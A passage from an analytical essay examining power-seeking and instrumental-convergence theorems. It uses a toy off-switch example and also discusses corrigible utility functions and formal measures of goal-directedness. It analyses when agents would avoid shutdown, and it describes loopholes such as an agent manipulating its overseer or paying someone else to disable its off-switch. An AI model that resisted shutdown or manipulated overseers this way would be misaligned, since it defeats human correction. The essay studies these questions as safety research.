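The two-move case is more complicated than the commenter suggested, because the opponent chooses the reply. Suppose one move leaves the opponent a single reply and another leaves four. The program assumes the opponent will pick the reply with the lowest score. The lowest of the five scores is among the four with probability 4/5, so that is the probability that the program prefers the move leaving one reply. At this depth, random scoring favours restricting the opponent, and the program's own freedom to move matters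 only when it looks further ahead.

### Results and actions

Turner concluded that agents tend to seek power because they care about observations or states of the world. The worked cases support him, but they show that the tendency also requires some actions to reduce what the agent can bring about. If the agent could reach equally many screen records after every first action, random utilities over those records would not favour any of those actions. The tendency appears when the agent can lose control over the results and its utility function treats everything it does after losing control as equivalent.

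He connected this with approval-directed agents, which choose the action that an overseer would rate most highly instead of planning for the best future observations. If the overseer's ratings reflect only which keys the agent should press, the agent has no reason of its own to keep the screen on. But an overseer who rates actions by their expected results may well rate ON higher because it leaves more possibilities open, and the agent will then choose it.

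An agent can care about its actions without caring about meaningless key presses. Gallow considers an agent that most wants to calculate digits of pi and must decide whether to continue or to pause and turn humanity's atoms to its own use. More computers would eventually give it more digits, but it might not want to interrupt the calculation. Gallow argues that we should not assume this possibility away, because the agent's choice is part of what happens. He therefore lets desires depend on the choice as well as its consequences. A preference for continuing to calculate is simple, unlike most of the functions in Turner's proof, which rank long lists of actions in no particular order.

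Turner's result also does not change how any particular agent behaves. Thorstad objects that we can infer little about what an agent will do with its actual utility function from how it would behave under most permuted variants of that function. He was criticising the argument that agents will avoid shutdown, but the objection applies equally to the even split between OFF and ON. Half of all random functions over action histories favour switching off, but Omohundro's chess robot still can't win any future games if someone turns it off.

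## How the count depends on what is treated as a separate outcome

We know the goal of Omohundro's chess robot, so we can predict what it will do about its off-switch without counting outcomes. When we don't know an agent's goal, we predict its behaviour by counting outcomes, and the prediction depends on which outcomes we treat as separate.

Suppose the three-step screen example has k distinguishable records after OFF and four after ON. If we draw all k + 4 utilities independently from one continuous distribution, each record is equally likely to have the highest, so

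P(OFF is best) = k/(k + 4).

If being switched off produces a single blank record, OFF is best with probability 1/5. If it produces four records that differ only in useless key presses, the probability is 1/2. Now suppose a switched-off agent can still imagine things, and pictures one of four images at each of steps 2 and 3. Then k is 16, and OFF is best with probability 16/20, or 4/5.

| What we treat as separate | After OFF | After ON | Probability that OFF is best |
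|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the screen is lit | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Final screen | 1 | 2 | 1/3 |
| Screen record | 1 | 4 | 1/5 |
| Screen record and keys pressed | 4 | 4 | 1/2 |
| Screen record and sheep pictured | 16 | 4 | 4/5 |

The first four rows describe the same world. As we divide its histories more finely, the agent's tendency to stay on appears, grows stronger and then disappears. A uniform prior treats every way of distributing the utilities over the outcomes as equally likely, so we can't conclude anything from it until we have listed the outcomes.

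### Dreamland

Thorstad builds an objection on this dependence. He starts from an environment that Turner and colleagues used to illustrate their theorem. An agent at a fork can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down, which puts it in a single state that it can never leave. Each room has an entrance and two further states. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay in either of these or move between them. The left-hand room is the same, except that the agent cannot stay in one of the two. In the long run, going right offers the most options and shutting down the fewest, so for most reward functions the best choice is to enter one of the rooms.

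Thorstad then replaces the shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move from any state in Dreamland to any other in one step, but it can never leave. Because it can visit these states in any order, every route through either room has a counterpart in Dreamland. The theorem now implies that most agents should prefer Dreamland to both rooms, whatever their discount rate. If engineers tie each Dreamland state to a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep, most agents should choose to count sheep forever.

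Defenders of the theorem can accept this conclusion, but then developers could easily remove the danger by teaching their agents about Dreamland. Or they can reply that any sophisticated agent would notice that the states in Dreamland are much alike and would value them similarly. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply but points out that it abandons the counting argument. If a large network of states can be worth no more to an agent than one shutdown state, we cannot conclude much from the fact that shutdown is one state.

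Few people would accept the first option, since it requires agents to care separately about each sheep. The second seems right, and the theorem remains mathematically valid under it. An agent that wants to win chess games has no reason to prefer one dream to another, but it has reason to distinguish a won game from a lost one. That is an assumption about what agents care about, and we cannot derive it from a diagram of states. Broome's rule, which allows a division between outcomes only where there is a reason to prefer one to the other, would supply such an assumption, but we would still have to specify the reasons.

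An agent might also care slightly which dream occurs. Suppose all 16 dreams share one random value between 0 and 1, and each adds its own small adjustment, drawn between −0.05 and 0.05. If the four screen records have independent random values between 0 and 1, OFF is best with probability 0.24. This is much closer to the 0.20 for a single blank screen than to the 0.80 for 16 unrelated dreams. The probability depends on how far the agent's values for the dreams can differ, and the number of dreams is a poor guide to that.

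### What permuted variants say about an actual agent

Thorstad objects that we learn little about an actual agent from permuted variants of its utility function, and this objection holds even if everyone agrees on the list of outcomes. Take an agent at the fork that values shutdown at 3, two states in the left-hand room at 2 each, two states in the right-hand room at 1 each, and everything else at 0. It will shut down. Swapping the value of shutdown with that of a state on the right would make it go right, and swapping it with that of a state on the left would make it go left. But the agent maximises the utility function it has, so the variants don't affect its decision.

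Thorstad considers the most natural argument for the variants' relevance, that the agent was lucky to have the utility function it has. On this argument, a slightly different design or training environment could easily have given it one of the others, most of which would lead it to avoid shutdown, so if developers train many such agents, many will resist being switched off. Thorstad replies with an example from his own life. When he meets an old lady at a crossing, he values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Different parents and a different upbringing might have changed him, but he finds it implausible that he could easily have ended up with the two values swapped.

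Adding more crimes doesn't help the argument. If blackmail is worth −150 to him and murder −500, there are 24 ways to assign the four values to the four options, and 18 of them make some crime the best option. But he is no more likely to become a criminal because the list has three crimes instead of one. He argues that a superintelligent agent could conclude from far less than perfect training data that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity.

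This is a strong objection to treating all variants as equally likely products of training. The example is weaker as evidence about machines. We know from meeting many people that few turn out to value robbery, and that knowledge doesn't carry over to a new kind of agent. The theorem cannot settle the matter, because the model contains no training process.

Thorstad also objects that avoiding shutdown is the wrong conclusion for an argument about catastrophe. If an agent is already trying to disempower humanity, its resistance to shutdown helps explain why people could not stop it, but doesn't show that agents will try to disempower anyone. Turner and colleagues conjectured that agents that weigh the distant future heavily would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. Thorstad replies that power, as Turner and colleagues define it, only makes an agent better able to achieve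 its goals, which might be to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

One agent's power also does not always reduce another's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could get whatever toppings they asked for. Each has complete control over the order without taking it from the others. Turner had earlier made the related point, in *A world in which the alignment problem seems lower-stakes*, that the danger from power-seeking also depends on the structure of the agent's environment.

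### Logs of past actions and structured goals

Thorstad made shutdown more attractive by adding states, and a log of past actions has the same effect if utility can depend on the log. A reader who argued with Turner about such logs could not see how such a small part of a huge environment could affect what most objectives favour.

Turner replied that the size of the log is irrelevant, and that instrumental convergence does disappear for most objectives in such an environment. But he also gave a reason to expect instrumental convergence in practice.

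The goals people might want to give an agent are "generally very structured", unlike random preferences over histories. As a first approximation, he suggested giving simpler utility functions more weight.

The reader thought that this weighting would restore the tendency, because hardly any functions of the action history are simple. Even a table that only marks each sequence of 50 key presses as good or bad needs 2⁵⁰ bits, about 10¹⁵. Turner was less sure, because many simple functions also refer to actions. A function that gives 1 if the log begins with a particular sequence of 50 presses, and 0 otherwise, needs little more than the 50 bits that spell out the sequence. He argued that it is much harder to reward a particular sequence of actions through states alone, and challenged the reader to write a state-based reward for Pac-Man that makes it optimal to begin by circling the level anticlockwise.

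Both points are correct, so the result depends on how much weight the simple functions about actions get compared with the simple functions about the world. Neither of them put numbers on this, but it is easy to do for the screen example. If a share q of an agent's possible goals are random functions over screen records and the rest are random functions over action sequences, OFF is best with probability 0.5 − 0.3q. That is 0.35 when q is one half and 0.23 when q is 0.9. The tendency to stay on remains under any mixture of the two kinds of goal and disappears completely only when all the goals are functions over action sequences.

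### Tarsney's random agents

Tarsney wanted to learn something about agents with unknown goals while assuming as little as possible about how those goals arise. He draws his random agent's utility function from a distribution that meets three conditions. Swapping the utilities of outcomes doesn't change how likely a function is. Every range of functions with positive volume has positive probability. And the chance that the agent is indifferent between all outcomes is zero.

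He then measures power by the lotteries an agent can bring about, where a lottery is a set of probabilities for the final outcomes. One position gives more power than another if it offers every lottery the other offers, plus others. Tarsney proves that a random agent will choose the more powerful position more often than not. If the smaller set of lotteries lies entirely in the interior of the larger one, the random agent chooses the larger with probability 1, because it can improve on its favourite lottery in the smaller set by shifting a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one.

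He applies this to survival. A living agent could do nothing and get roughly the same lottery as a dead one, so survival offers everything that death offers and usually more. This argument, too, depends on what counts as one outcome. Suppose that in the screen example the agent gains a key that blanks the screen while it is on. If a blank screen counts as the same outcome whether OFF or the key caused it, ON offers a blank, a 0 and a 1, and OFF offers only the blank. ON is then never worse, and an agent that tosses a coin when indifferent picks ON with probability 5/6. If the two blanks count as different outcomes, ON no longer offers everything that OFF does, and OFF is best with probability 1/4.

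Tarsney has a more permissive measure for cases like this. It lets us swap outcomes before we compare the two sets of lotteries, as Turner and colleagues did. This measure still ranks ON above OFF, but in general it guarantees only that a random agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the less powerful one.

He also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what random agents will probably choose. Suppose one button lets the agent rule out one of three screens and leaves the other two equally likely. A second button lets it raise the chance of one screen to 3/5 and leaves the others with 1/5 each. An agent that values two screens at 1 and the third at 0 prefers the first button, which gives it an expected value of 1, compared with 4/5 for the second. An agent that values only one screen at 1 prefers the second button, which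 gives it 3/5, compared with 1/2 for the first. Either kind of agent could be equally likely to value any of the screens, so listing the outcomes and ruling out favouritism between them doesn't determine which button random agents will probably choose. We also need to know how many screens they are likely to value.

Tarsney thinks his results will be more useful for agents that might gain absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Nearly every random agent would want absolute power. He also says it is arguably impossible if we divide outcomes finely enough. If each of the eight action sequences in the screen example is a separate outcome, the agent's first key press rules out four of them, whichever key it chooses.

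### A cost for staying on

Tarsney's framework leaves out preferences about the agent's own actions, such as an aversion to seeking power, and he discusses them only in his conclusion. He accepts that no goal would then be certain to attract every agent, because an agent could have an arbitrarily strong aversion to any action. But if we know nothing about an agent's basic preferences, an aversion to power-seeking is no more likely than an attraction to it. Agents with preferences about their own actions might therefore still be more likely, on balance, to choose powerful positions. He says that a full treatment would need a separate paper.

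At first sight this contradicts Turner, who found that the tendency disappears when utility can depend on actions. A small calculation, which neither of them made, reconciles the two. Suppose an agent values each of the five screen records at a random number between 0 and 1 and also pays a fixed cost c, between 0 and 1, for staying on. If the blank record is worth x, OFF is best when all four other records are worth less than x + c. Averaging over x gives

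P(OFF is best) = ∫₀¹ min(1, x + c)⁴ dx = c + (1 − c⁵)/5.

If the agent instead gets a bonus of c for staying on, OFF is best with probability (1 − c)⁵/5. If a cost and a bonus are equally likely, as Tarsney's remark suggests, the probability that OFF is best is the average of its values in the two cases.

| Size of c | Cost for staying on | Bonus for staying on | Cost or bonus equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
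| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

An aversion to staying on has a large effect if it is known in advance, and a penalty of 0.3 makes the agent indifferent, on average, between the two moves. The effect is smaller if the aversion was equally likely to be an attraction. It still weakens the tendency to stay on, because OFF starts at only 0.20. A bonus for staying on can lower that figure by at most 0.20, but a penalty can raise it by as much as 0.80. The average reaches 0.50 only at c = 1, when the screen no longer affects the choice, which then depends entirely on whether the agent likes or dislikes staying on.

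Turner's even split is the corresponding extreme for random functions over action sequences, where the value of what the screen shows makes no separate contribution. Tarsney's remark holds for agents that care about both their actions and the results. The more an agent cares about its actions relative to the results, the closer the probability comes to one half, but it never exceeds one half as long as liking and disliking are equally likely.

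We could drop that assumption too. At c = 0.5, OFF becomes the more likely choice only if the probability that the agent is averse rather than attracted exceeds about 0.72. Developers try to make their systems averse to seizing power, so the true probability may be far from one half, but we can't find it by counting possible functions.

### What random desires favour

Gallow is more explicit than the other writers about which outcomes he counts. In a "small world" decision, two different acts could lead to the same outcome, but in a "grand world" decision they cannot, because the description of each outcome includes the agent's choice or its immediate effects. He thinks arguments about catastrophe should use grand-world decisions, because those are the ones real agents face.

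In a version of one of Gallow's examples, three keys always produce a blank screen, a 0 and a 1 respectively, and a fourth produces one of the three at random. If only the screen matters, no desires make the fourth key strictly better than every other key, since one of the others always produces the agent's favourite screen. If the outcome also records which key the agent pressed, the agent may prefer the fourth key because it likes surprises. Gallow proves that when an agent with random desires faces n acts in a grand-world decision, it chooses each of them with probability at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, so it chooses the fourth key with probability at least 1/8. If we draw the desires from a normal distribution, the probability is about 0.19.

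His result that random desires are equally likely to favour either of two acts holds however we describe the outcomes. It is compatible with the 1/5 for OFF in the screen example because OFF is equally likely to beat or lose to each complete plan that begins with ON, but has to beat all four to be the best first move.

Gallow finds that agents with random desires are biased towards predictable acts and towards having more choices later. In many simple decisions, they also favour keeping those desires. He finds no general bias towards the other four items on Bostrom's list.

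In his example, Sia will later choose between a and b, and can first adopt new desires that would make her choose a. Suppose she cares only about which of the two she gets. If she now prefers b, she should keep her desires, and if she prefers a, it makes no difference. If she settles ties with a coin toss, she keeps her desires with probability 3/4. If she might also care about whether her desires have changed, she can reach three outcomes: a with her old desires, b with her old desires, or a with her new ones. If the values of all three are independent and identically distributed, she keeps her desires with probability 2/3.

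Both descriptions favour keeping the desires, so this tendency is less fragile than the tendency to stay on. But Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require agents to preserve their goals.

The bias towards having more choices depends on how outcomes are described. In the game with five daily prizes, Sia takes the first one with probability 1/5 because Gallow stipulates that an outcome records just her choices and the prize she receives. Now suppose that after taking a prize she can go for one of two walks on each remaining day, and that the outcome also records the walks. If she takes the prize on the first day, she has 16 ways to spend the four remaining days. If she takes it on the second, third, fourth or fifth day, the number of ways is 8, 4, 2 or 1. That makes 31 outcomes, so she now takes the first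 prize with probability 16/31, although the prizes and the rules for winning them are the same.

Gallow also warns that a bias towards an outcome doesn't make that outcome likely. People who have to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are unlikely to choose either. Similarly, an agent could be unlikely to exterminate humanity even if it is more likely to do that than to devote itself to gardening. He doubts that extermination is even the more likely of the two, because other agents tend to force decisions on an agent, so a world without humans might offer it fewer choices.

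### Forbidding a single action

The random functions in Turner's proof give every action sequence its own value. An action-history utility can also be very simple, and then it can make a definite prediction. A participant in the discussion of Turner's result described one meant to make an agent corrigible, which means that it does not resist attempts to correct it or switch it off:

u(h) = 0 if the agent disables its off-switch at any point in h, and R(final state) otherwise.

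R gives every final state a positive value. Suppose it gives 0.9 to a digit on the final screen and 0.1 to a blank. If the agent leaves the off-switch alone, its overseer will switch it off with probability 1/2, so the agent's expected value is 0.5. An agent maximising R alone would disable the switch and get 0.9. Under the full function, disabling the switch is worth 0, so the agent leaves it alone. The same holds for every positive R, so the agent will never disable the switch if it has any alternative, even when we draw R at random.

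This function separates histories in which the agent disables the switch from those in which it does not, and ignores every other difference between the agent's actions. It has little in common with most of the functions Turner counts, although both kinds score actions. The participant who described it called it "hacky" because it just rules out the bad action. The agent has no reason to seek correction, and it may still benefit from manipulating its overseer. In the example, talking the overseer out of switching it off would raise its expected utility from 0.5 to 0.9.

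Another participant thought the problem was deeper, because whether people control an agent depends on what would happen if they tried to correct it, and a record of what did happen may not show this. A utility function over whole policies could reflect this, since a policy also specifies what the agent would do in situations that never arise. But this makes the list of outcomes even longer. Of the 128 deterministic policies in the screen example, 64 begin with OFF and 64 with ON, so random utilities over policies favour neither move.

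The same participant suggested considering which features of a policy affect its utility. If only the screen record matters, all 64 policies that begin with OFF produce the same record, and the 64 that begin with ON divide into four groups of 16, so OFF again has probability 1/5. On this view, an agent tends to seek power when most policies lead to much the same features and a few lead to many different ones. The participant had no proof of this, and the suggestion does not settle which features would affect a real agent's utility.

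Even the rule about the off-switch requires somebody to decide which histories count as "disabling" it. If a history counts only when the agent cuts the wire itself, the agent can pay somebody else to cut it without losing any utility. If letting a faulty switch go unrepaired also counts, an agent that doesn't know about the fault could get zero utility for a day of otherwise blameless work.

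## Telling a real goal from an after-the-fact description

The main reply to the triviality objection is that a utility function explains what an agent does only if it is shorter than the behaviour and predicts what the agent will do in new cases. A utility function constructed afterwards to fit the behaviour usually copies it and so is just as long, while a rule against disabling an off-switch fits in one sentence.

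Suppose a mouse reaches a fork 50 times, and each time a coin toss has decided whether some cheese is on the left or the right. The mouse finds the cheese every time. A list of its turns takes 50 bits. A utility function that assigns 1 to exactly this list and 0 to every other takes slightly more than 50 bits, and it doesn't help predict the 51st turn. The description "the mouse wants the cheese" takes only a few words, fits all 50 turns and predicts the next one. A mouse that turned at random would find the cheese all 50 times with a probability of about 1 in 10¹⁵.

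Shah's recipe does give a prediction for the 51st fork, but only because it builds the utility function from the mouse's whole policy, so anyone who can write the function down already knows what the mouse will do.

A description can be short and predict behaviour correctly without identifying a real goal. "The mouse turns towards the smell" is as short as "the mouse wants the cheese" and fits the same turns. We can separate the two by changing the maze so that the route to the cheese begins with a turn away from the smell. Shah made the same point about two programs that play noughts and crosses perfectly, one by searching ahead and the other by looking up each position in a table. If the rules for winning changed, only the searching program would go on winning.

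### Tables too large to build

Most of the functions in Turner's proof about action histories have no short description. In his four-pixel example, a function with a separate value for every sequence of 50 actions needs 4⁵⁰ entries, about 10³⁰. With one bit per entry, the table would fill nearly 20 million one-terabyte drives for every person alive. For sequences of 133 actions, it would have about 10⁸⁰ entries, a common estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

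A policy with no pattern is just as unwieldy, because in the same example it has to specify an action for about 4 × 10²⁹ situations. One of Leike's co-authors used this against Shah, arguing that it is probably physically impossible to build a policy that is effectively random over long histories. Any machine that people build must then have a much shorter description than a table, and he took this as a reason to expect some degree of goal-directed behaviour.

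Shah replied that one could still build the twitching robot, which needs only a few components and doesn't store the 10³⁰ sequences it might produce. A machine that always presses 0 also has no goal, yet its policy is one of the shortest possible. Shah agreed with the broader point to the extent that it concerned economic efficiency, meaning which machines people find worth building. The size of the table rules out almost every policy, but many of those that remain are short and have no goal.

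### Which action-history utilities are simple

A simplicity prior typically halves a utility function's weight for each extra bit in its description. This removes nearly all the weight from action-history utilities that rank long lists of key presses arbitrarily, but three kinds of function keep a substantial share.

| What the function scores | Example in the screen world | Best first move |
|---|---|---|
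| A result | The final screen shows 1 | ON |
| A rule about actions | Press 0 at step 2, lit screen or not | Either |
| A rule about actions | Press OFF at step 1 | OFF |
| A result combined with a rule | The final screen shows 1, but 0 if the agent ever pressed 0 | ON |

To work out the effect in a small case, suppose an invented language has nine phrases of equal length, all given the same weight. Three name a final screen (blank, 0 or 1), and six name a rule about one press (OFF or ON at step 1, and 0 or 1 at each of steps 2 and 3). One screen phrase favours OFF and two favour ON. One rule favours OFF, one favours ON, and the other four leave the agent indifferent at step 1. If the agent tosses a coin when indifferent, it picks OFF with probability (1 + 1 + 4 × ½)/9 = 4/9.

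That is a little below the 1/2 that Turner found for random action-history utilities. The figure falls further if the language has more short phrases for things that require a lit screen. With ten instead of two, it is 4/17, or 24 per cent. A simplicity prior therefore restores some of the tendency to stay on, by an amount that depends on how many simple results the agent would lose by switching off.

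This prior allows rules about actions, because "press OFF at step 1" is as short as "end on a 1", but it penalises combinations. If each phrase takes 8 bits, adding a rule to a result divides the weight by 256, and the 18 result-and-rule pairs together have less than 1 per cent of the total weight of the nine single phrases. The prior therefore gives little help to a developer who wants an agent to pursue a result and also keep a rule, though a few bits of deliberate design would outweigh it.

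As Shah pointed out in the discussion of Grace's essay, anyone who assumes that an agent cares about simple things has already assumed that it has a goal.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we may credit a thing with goals and desires when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. In his terms, we take the *intentional stance* towards something when we predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and the *physical stance* when we predict it from the laws of physics and what the thing is made of.

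Dennett's example of an empty use of the intentional stance is a lectern. Someone could describe it as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. Dennett pointed out that this description gives us no predictive power we did not already have, because we knew the lectern would do nothing and chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the choice between stances into a calculation and discusses three of Dennett's cases. A falling stone is easier to predict with Newton's laws, because a desire to reach the ground would not explain its parabolic path. A thermostat is borderline, because "start heating when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. For the network that chooses moves in the Go program AlphaGo, "it wants to win at Go"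 is much shorter than a mechanical description, which is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

Their method compares two hypotheses about a system's recorded actions. A device maps inputs directly to outputs. An agent has a utility function and usually takes the best action for it, with some chance of a mistake. Let M_d be the probability of the recorded actions averaged over all the devices under consideration, with each device weighted by its prior probability, and let M_g be the same average over the agents. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, then by Bayes' rule

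P(agent | actions) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Their devices react only to the last move and to what is directly in front of the triangle. Their agents have the goal of reaching one of the balloons. The table gives the negative logarithm of the probability that each hypothesis assigned to a path. Lower values are better, and a gap of 1 multiplies the odds in favour of the lower-scoring hypothesis by about 2.7.

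| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device (92%) |

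The result in the fifth row depends on letting agents change their goals. If they can't, the agent hypothesis scores 92.1 and the device hypothesis scores better. In the last row, neither hypothesis does better than assigning each move probability 1/4, which would score 138.6.

This experiment rules out rationalising utility functions because its list of goals contains only the four balloons. Running in circles would be optimal for a function that rewards circling, but Orseau and colleagues did not include one. They also describe a universal version that gives every computable device and utility function, including the rationalising ones, a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length of its description in bits.

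Take a device with a description of 100 bits. A utility function that rewards doing whatever the device does needs those 100 bits and perhaps 10 more for the instruction to reward it. Both descriptions predict the same actions, so if each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability, the device is 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as probable as this particular agent. More observations never change those odds. An agent's advantage over a device is also limited, because a program that takes any goal and works out the best actions is itself a device. Describing an agent as a device therefore adds at most the length of that program. If computing time is ignored, neither hypothesis can ever be more probable than the other by more than a fixed factor.

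Orseau and colleagues considered a prior that also penalises a device for the time it takes to compute its actions. The agent hypothesis is not penalised for the time its planning takes, and they warned that "everything may look like an agent". They suggested squaring the penalty on utility functions, which gives a function of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−2ℓ). The copied function then has a weight of 2⁻²²⁰ against the device's 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the device is about 10³⁶ times as probable, ignoring the small time penalty on a device that merely reacts. Under this rule, a goal is the more probable explanation only if its description is less than half as long as the best direct description of the behaviour. "It wants to win at Go" easily meets this condition, but a utility function that copies the behaviour never can.

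### Charging for the beliefs as well

An after-the-fact description can copy the behaviour into an agent's beliefs as well as into its utility function. Suppose we describe the machine wired to press OFF, 1 and 0 as wanting only to avoid an explosion and believing that every other sequence will cause one. This goal is simple and sensible, and the behaviour is optimal given those beliefs, because the beliefs specify the three key presses. An observer who does not know what an agent believes has a similar problem. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites proofs that gaps between an agent's internal model and its real environment limit what anyone can infer about its goals.

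The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed a measure that charges for both. Let C be a measure of complexity that combines the length of a program with the time and memory it uses. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are beliefs ζ and a utility function U such that every policy π′ that does at least as well as π, judged by U and ζ, satisfies

C(π′) ≥ C(U) + D(ζ₀‖ζ) + g.

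The term D(ζ₀‖ζ) measures how far the beliefs depart from a default ζ₀ that gives more weight to simple environments. The score g is the number of bits needed to specify the simplest policy that performs as well, minus the bits needed to specify the goal and the beliefs. If the policy takes 400 bits, the goal 100 and the beliefs 50, the score is 250.

A 400-bit policy with no goal behind it scores about zero even when it is paired with a utility function that rationalises it. That function contains the policy, so it is also about 400 bits long, and subtracting its length cancels the gain. The twitching robot also scores close to zero, but for a different reason. The policies that do at least as well as the robot always include its own, which takes only a few bits to describe, so no choice of goal can raise the score much. The same limit applies to a thermostat. Kosoy's measure therefore combines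 having a goal with being hard to match, and a simple system that reliably pursues a simple goal scores low.

The score also depends on whether programs are penalised for the computation they use. Without a penalty, a short program that searches every line of play to the end of the game will beat any existing chess machine, so the machine's score for "win at chess" is close to zero. A high score requires either a penalty on computation or an environment so varied that no program can work out the best policy. Kosoy also conjectured that highly intelligent policies have essentially well-defined goals and beliefs, but later thought that her formal statement of this was false and that another version might work.

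### Predicting behaviour from a chosen target

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) also start from Dennett in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, but they handle rationalising functions by choosing what the utility function may depend on. They treat a decision as goal-directed with respect to a utility function to the extent that we can predict it well by supposing it optimises that function.

To make predictions, they need a model of imperfect agents with the same goal. For each level of expected utility that an agent could reach, they take the most random policy that reaches it, so that the model assumes nothing beyond the goal and the level of success. If there is a single decision, this policy chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(β × expected utility). At β = 0 it is completely random, and it approaches perfect play as β grows. In a Markov decision process, the measure,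 which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is

MEG(π) = max over β of E_π[ Σₜ ( ln π_β(aₜ | sₜ) − ln(1/k) ) ],

where aₜ is the action at step t, sₜ is the state, π_β is the model policy and k is the number of available actions. The second logarithm is the score of a random guess, so MEG measures how much better than guessing the goal predicts the behaviour.

"Measuring Goal-Directedness" gives the example of a mouse at a fork that goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The model fits best at β = ln 2, where it also goes to the cheese with probability 0.8. Its average log-probability is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln ½ = −0.69 for a random guess. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). A mouse that always finds the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, the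 maximum for one decision between two actions.

Adding a constant to the utility function or rescaling it leaves MEG unchanged. A constant function scores 0, because the most random policy already achieves the only possible utility. This removes the degenerate solution that troubled Ng and Russell. MEG is also 0 for any utility that the agent cannot affect. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues count avoidance as evidence that the cheese matters to the mouse, but mention that one could put a minus sign on the score instead.

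If we don't know the utility function, we choose a set of target variables and take the highest score over all functions of those variables. Whether a rationalising function counts as a real goal then depends on which variables we choose. In the screen example, the maximum score is 3 ln 2 ≈ 2.08, because there are three choices between two keys.

| Agent's fixed behaviour | Target: final screen | Target: screen record | Target: key presses |
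|---|---|---|---|
| OFF-1-0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 2.08 |
| ON-0-1 | 1.39 | 2.08 | 2.08 |

A preference for a blank screen predicts the wired machine's first press, but the later presses don't affect the screen, so it predicts them no better than chance. If utility may depend on the presses themselves, the score rises to the maximum. MacDermott and colleagues generalise this, stating that every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed with respect to its own actions if the class of utility functions is rich enough. They therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would have little point.

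Leaving actions out of the target does not always help. In the second row of the table, the score for the screen record reaches its maximum because, while the screen is on, the record shows both digits the agent pressed. A machine wired to press ON, 0 and 1 would get the same score as an agent that chose those digits to produce the picture.

MacDermott and colleagues prove a theorem that explains this pattern. If a decision affects one variable only through a second, it is at least as goal-directed towards the second as towards the first. An agent with a goal for next week must therefore also appear to have one for tomorrow. This lets an observer look for signs of the goal before the week is over, but the score can't be used to distinguish an end from the means to it.

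They tested the measure on a small grid with a cliff along one edge and wind that sometimes pushes the agent towards it. An optimal policy's score fell towards 0 as they made more of its moves random. When they enlarged the goal region from one square to four, the score for the true reward fell, because more policies do well when the goal is easy to reach, so success is weaker evidence of trying. *Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness* applies a similar idea in a different measure, which credits a policy for reaching a goal and subtracts a term for how easy the goal is to reach.

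When MacDermott and colleagues let the algorithm search for a utility function over the grid's squares, the score stayed high even for the larger goal region. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a function that rewarded only those squares predicted its path better than the reward it was maximising. The search therefore gave the agent a narrower goal than its real one, which is a mild form of writing the goal to fit the behaviour.

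### Asking what would change the policy

All these scores depend on the situations in which the agent was observed. Two policies that differ only in their first move can get very different MEG scores, because they then spend their time in different places. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that testing how a system behaves after a change might separate true goals from spurious ones.

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts such a test from earlier work by Kenton and others, in which an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if it knew its decisions influenced the world differently. The wired machine fails because it would press OFF, 1 and 0 even if somebody swapped the keys. A mouse passes if it takes a new route when the cheese moves behind a wall.

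In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) formalise the condition as part of a theory of when a group acts as one agent. A constant utility function would make everything in a causal model count as an agent without yielding any real prediction. They therefore call something a *non-trivial* agent only if it responds rationally to its utility function and its policy differs between at least two ways the rest of the world could work.

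This excludes the lectern and the wired machine, but the definition does not require the change of policy to serve the goal. A faulty machine might press different keys whenever someone rewires the screen, for no reason connected with the picture. Its policy changes, and every policy is a rational response to a constant utility function, so the machine counts as a non-trivial agent with that function. To exclude it, the definition needs a further condition on the utility function, such as that it rank some of the available policies above others.

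### Choosing a language and a list of variables

The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. In the nine-phrase language above, the agent chose OFF with probability 4/9. If we shorten the phrase "press OFF at step 1" by three bits and change nothing else, its weight becomes eight times as large and the probability rises to 11/16. Translating from one programming language to another adds at most a fixed number of bits, so the choice of language hardly matters for long descriptions. For goals as short as "end on a 1", a few bits can decide which goal the prior favours.

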